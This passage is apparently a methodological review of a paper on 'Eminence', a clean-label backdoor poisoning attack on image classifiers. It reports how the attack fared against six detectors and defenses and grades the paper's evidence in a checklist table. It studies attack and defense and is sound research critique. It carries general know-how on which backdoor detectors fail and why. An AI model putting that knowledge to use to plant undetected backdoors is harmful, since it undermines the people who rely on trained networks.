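Feng and colleagues tested three detectors that screen inputs while the network is in use. Two, Beatrix and IBD-PSC, typically found less than 10% of the triggered images. The third, *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), did better. It multiplies all pixel values by factors such as 3, 5 and 7 and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, as it tends to do when a trigger is present.

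Feng and colleagues attribute this result to the detector's aggressive design and expect the detector to find much less at lower, realistic poisoning rates. Guo and colleagues' work gives this some support, because they derive the effect for networks that have seen a lot of poison or have overfitted to it. But Eminence's tests supposedly used a poisoning rate of only 0.01%, and the detector still worked better than the other two. The same detector had a detection rate of zero against ShadowPrint. The papers do not explain why the results differ so much for two such similar attacks.

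They also tested three defenses that try to prevent or remove the backdoor, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, and the attack's success rate stayed above 85%. None of the six defenses searches the training images for the pattern before training. A frequency test would be worth trying, because Zeng and colleagues found that such a test easily detects the standard version of Narcissus, whose optimized pattern contains many high frequencies.

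### The checks one by one

| Check | Result | Passage that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state the attacker's access? | Partly met | The threat model defines three settings, but the experimental setup does not name the black-box surrogate images |
| Does the attack work on unfamiliar architectures? | Met | The transformer results, with a ResNet-34 as surrogate |
| Does it work on several datasets? | Met | The results for three datasets, all with small images |
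| Does the success rate exclude images of the target class? | Partly met | The definition counts "misclassified" images, which implies the exclusion without stating it |
| Would an unpoisoned network make the same errors? | Not reported | The evaluation gives success rates only for poisoned networks |
| Are there enough trials? | Not reported | The setup and results give no number of runs, random seeds or margins of error |
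| Is the budget clear? | Partly met | The setup gives the rate but no image counts, and does not describe how the attacker picks the five images |
| Do the compared attacks have equal budgets? | Partly met | The setup fixes one poisoning rate for all experiments, but gives no trigger strengths for the other attacks |
| Is the strength of the trigger stated? | Not reported | The trigger formula contains α and δ, without the values used in the main tests |
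| Did anyone measure how visible it is? | Not met | The section on visualization contains only example images |
| Does the attack survive changes to the network? | Met | The results for three defenses, one of which fine-tunes the network |
| Did a conspicuous attack face the same detectors? | Not reported | The detection results cover only Eminence |
| Did the defender know about the attack? | Not met | All six defenses predate it, with no version adapted to it |
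| Does the guarantee cover the networks tested? | Not met | The proof's list of assumptions includes a strongly convex loss |
| Can others repeat the tests? | Partly met | The authors published their code, but its usage example leaves the pattern and its weight for the user to fill in |

### What the paper establishes

The paper makes a good case that an optimized pattern on very few training images can plant a backdoor in many kinds of network. Each combination may have had only one training run, so small differences in success rate mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain more than a hundred high rates. The evidence on detection is mixed, and the paper does not establish that the trigger is hard to see, that the attack works with surrogate images unlike the victim's, or that the theory accounts for the results.

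The most informative addition would be a test of the trigger on unpoisoned networks, because optimized patterns can fool a network without any poisoning. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), the triggers had success rates of up to 45.7% on a clean model and up to 99.0% after poisoning. Eminence's pattern pushes all images it is added to toward the same features, so a clean network might already put most of them in one class.

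This probably doesn't explain most of Eminence's success, because the attacker computes the pattern without reference to the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a clean network would have to pick the right one of 200 classes by luck. But the pattern could have already favored the target class, and only the missing test on a clean network, which requires no poisoned training, can rule that out. Repeating the test on networks trained with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 poisoned images, with several training runs for each number, would also show how many images the attack needs and whether failures decline exponentially, as the theory predicts.
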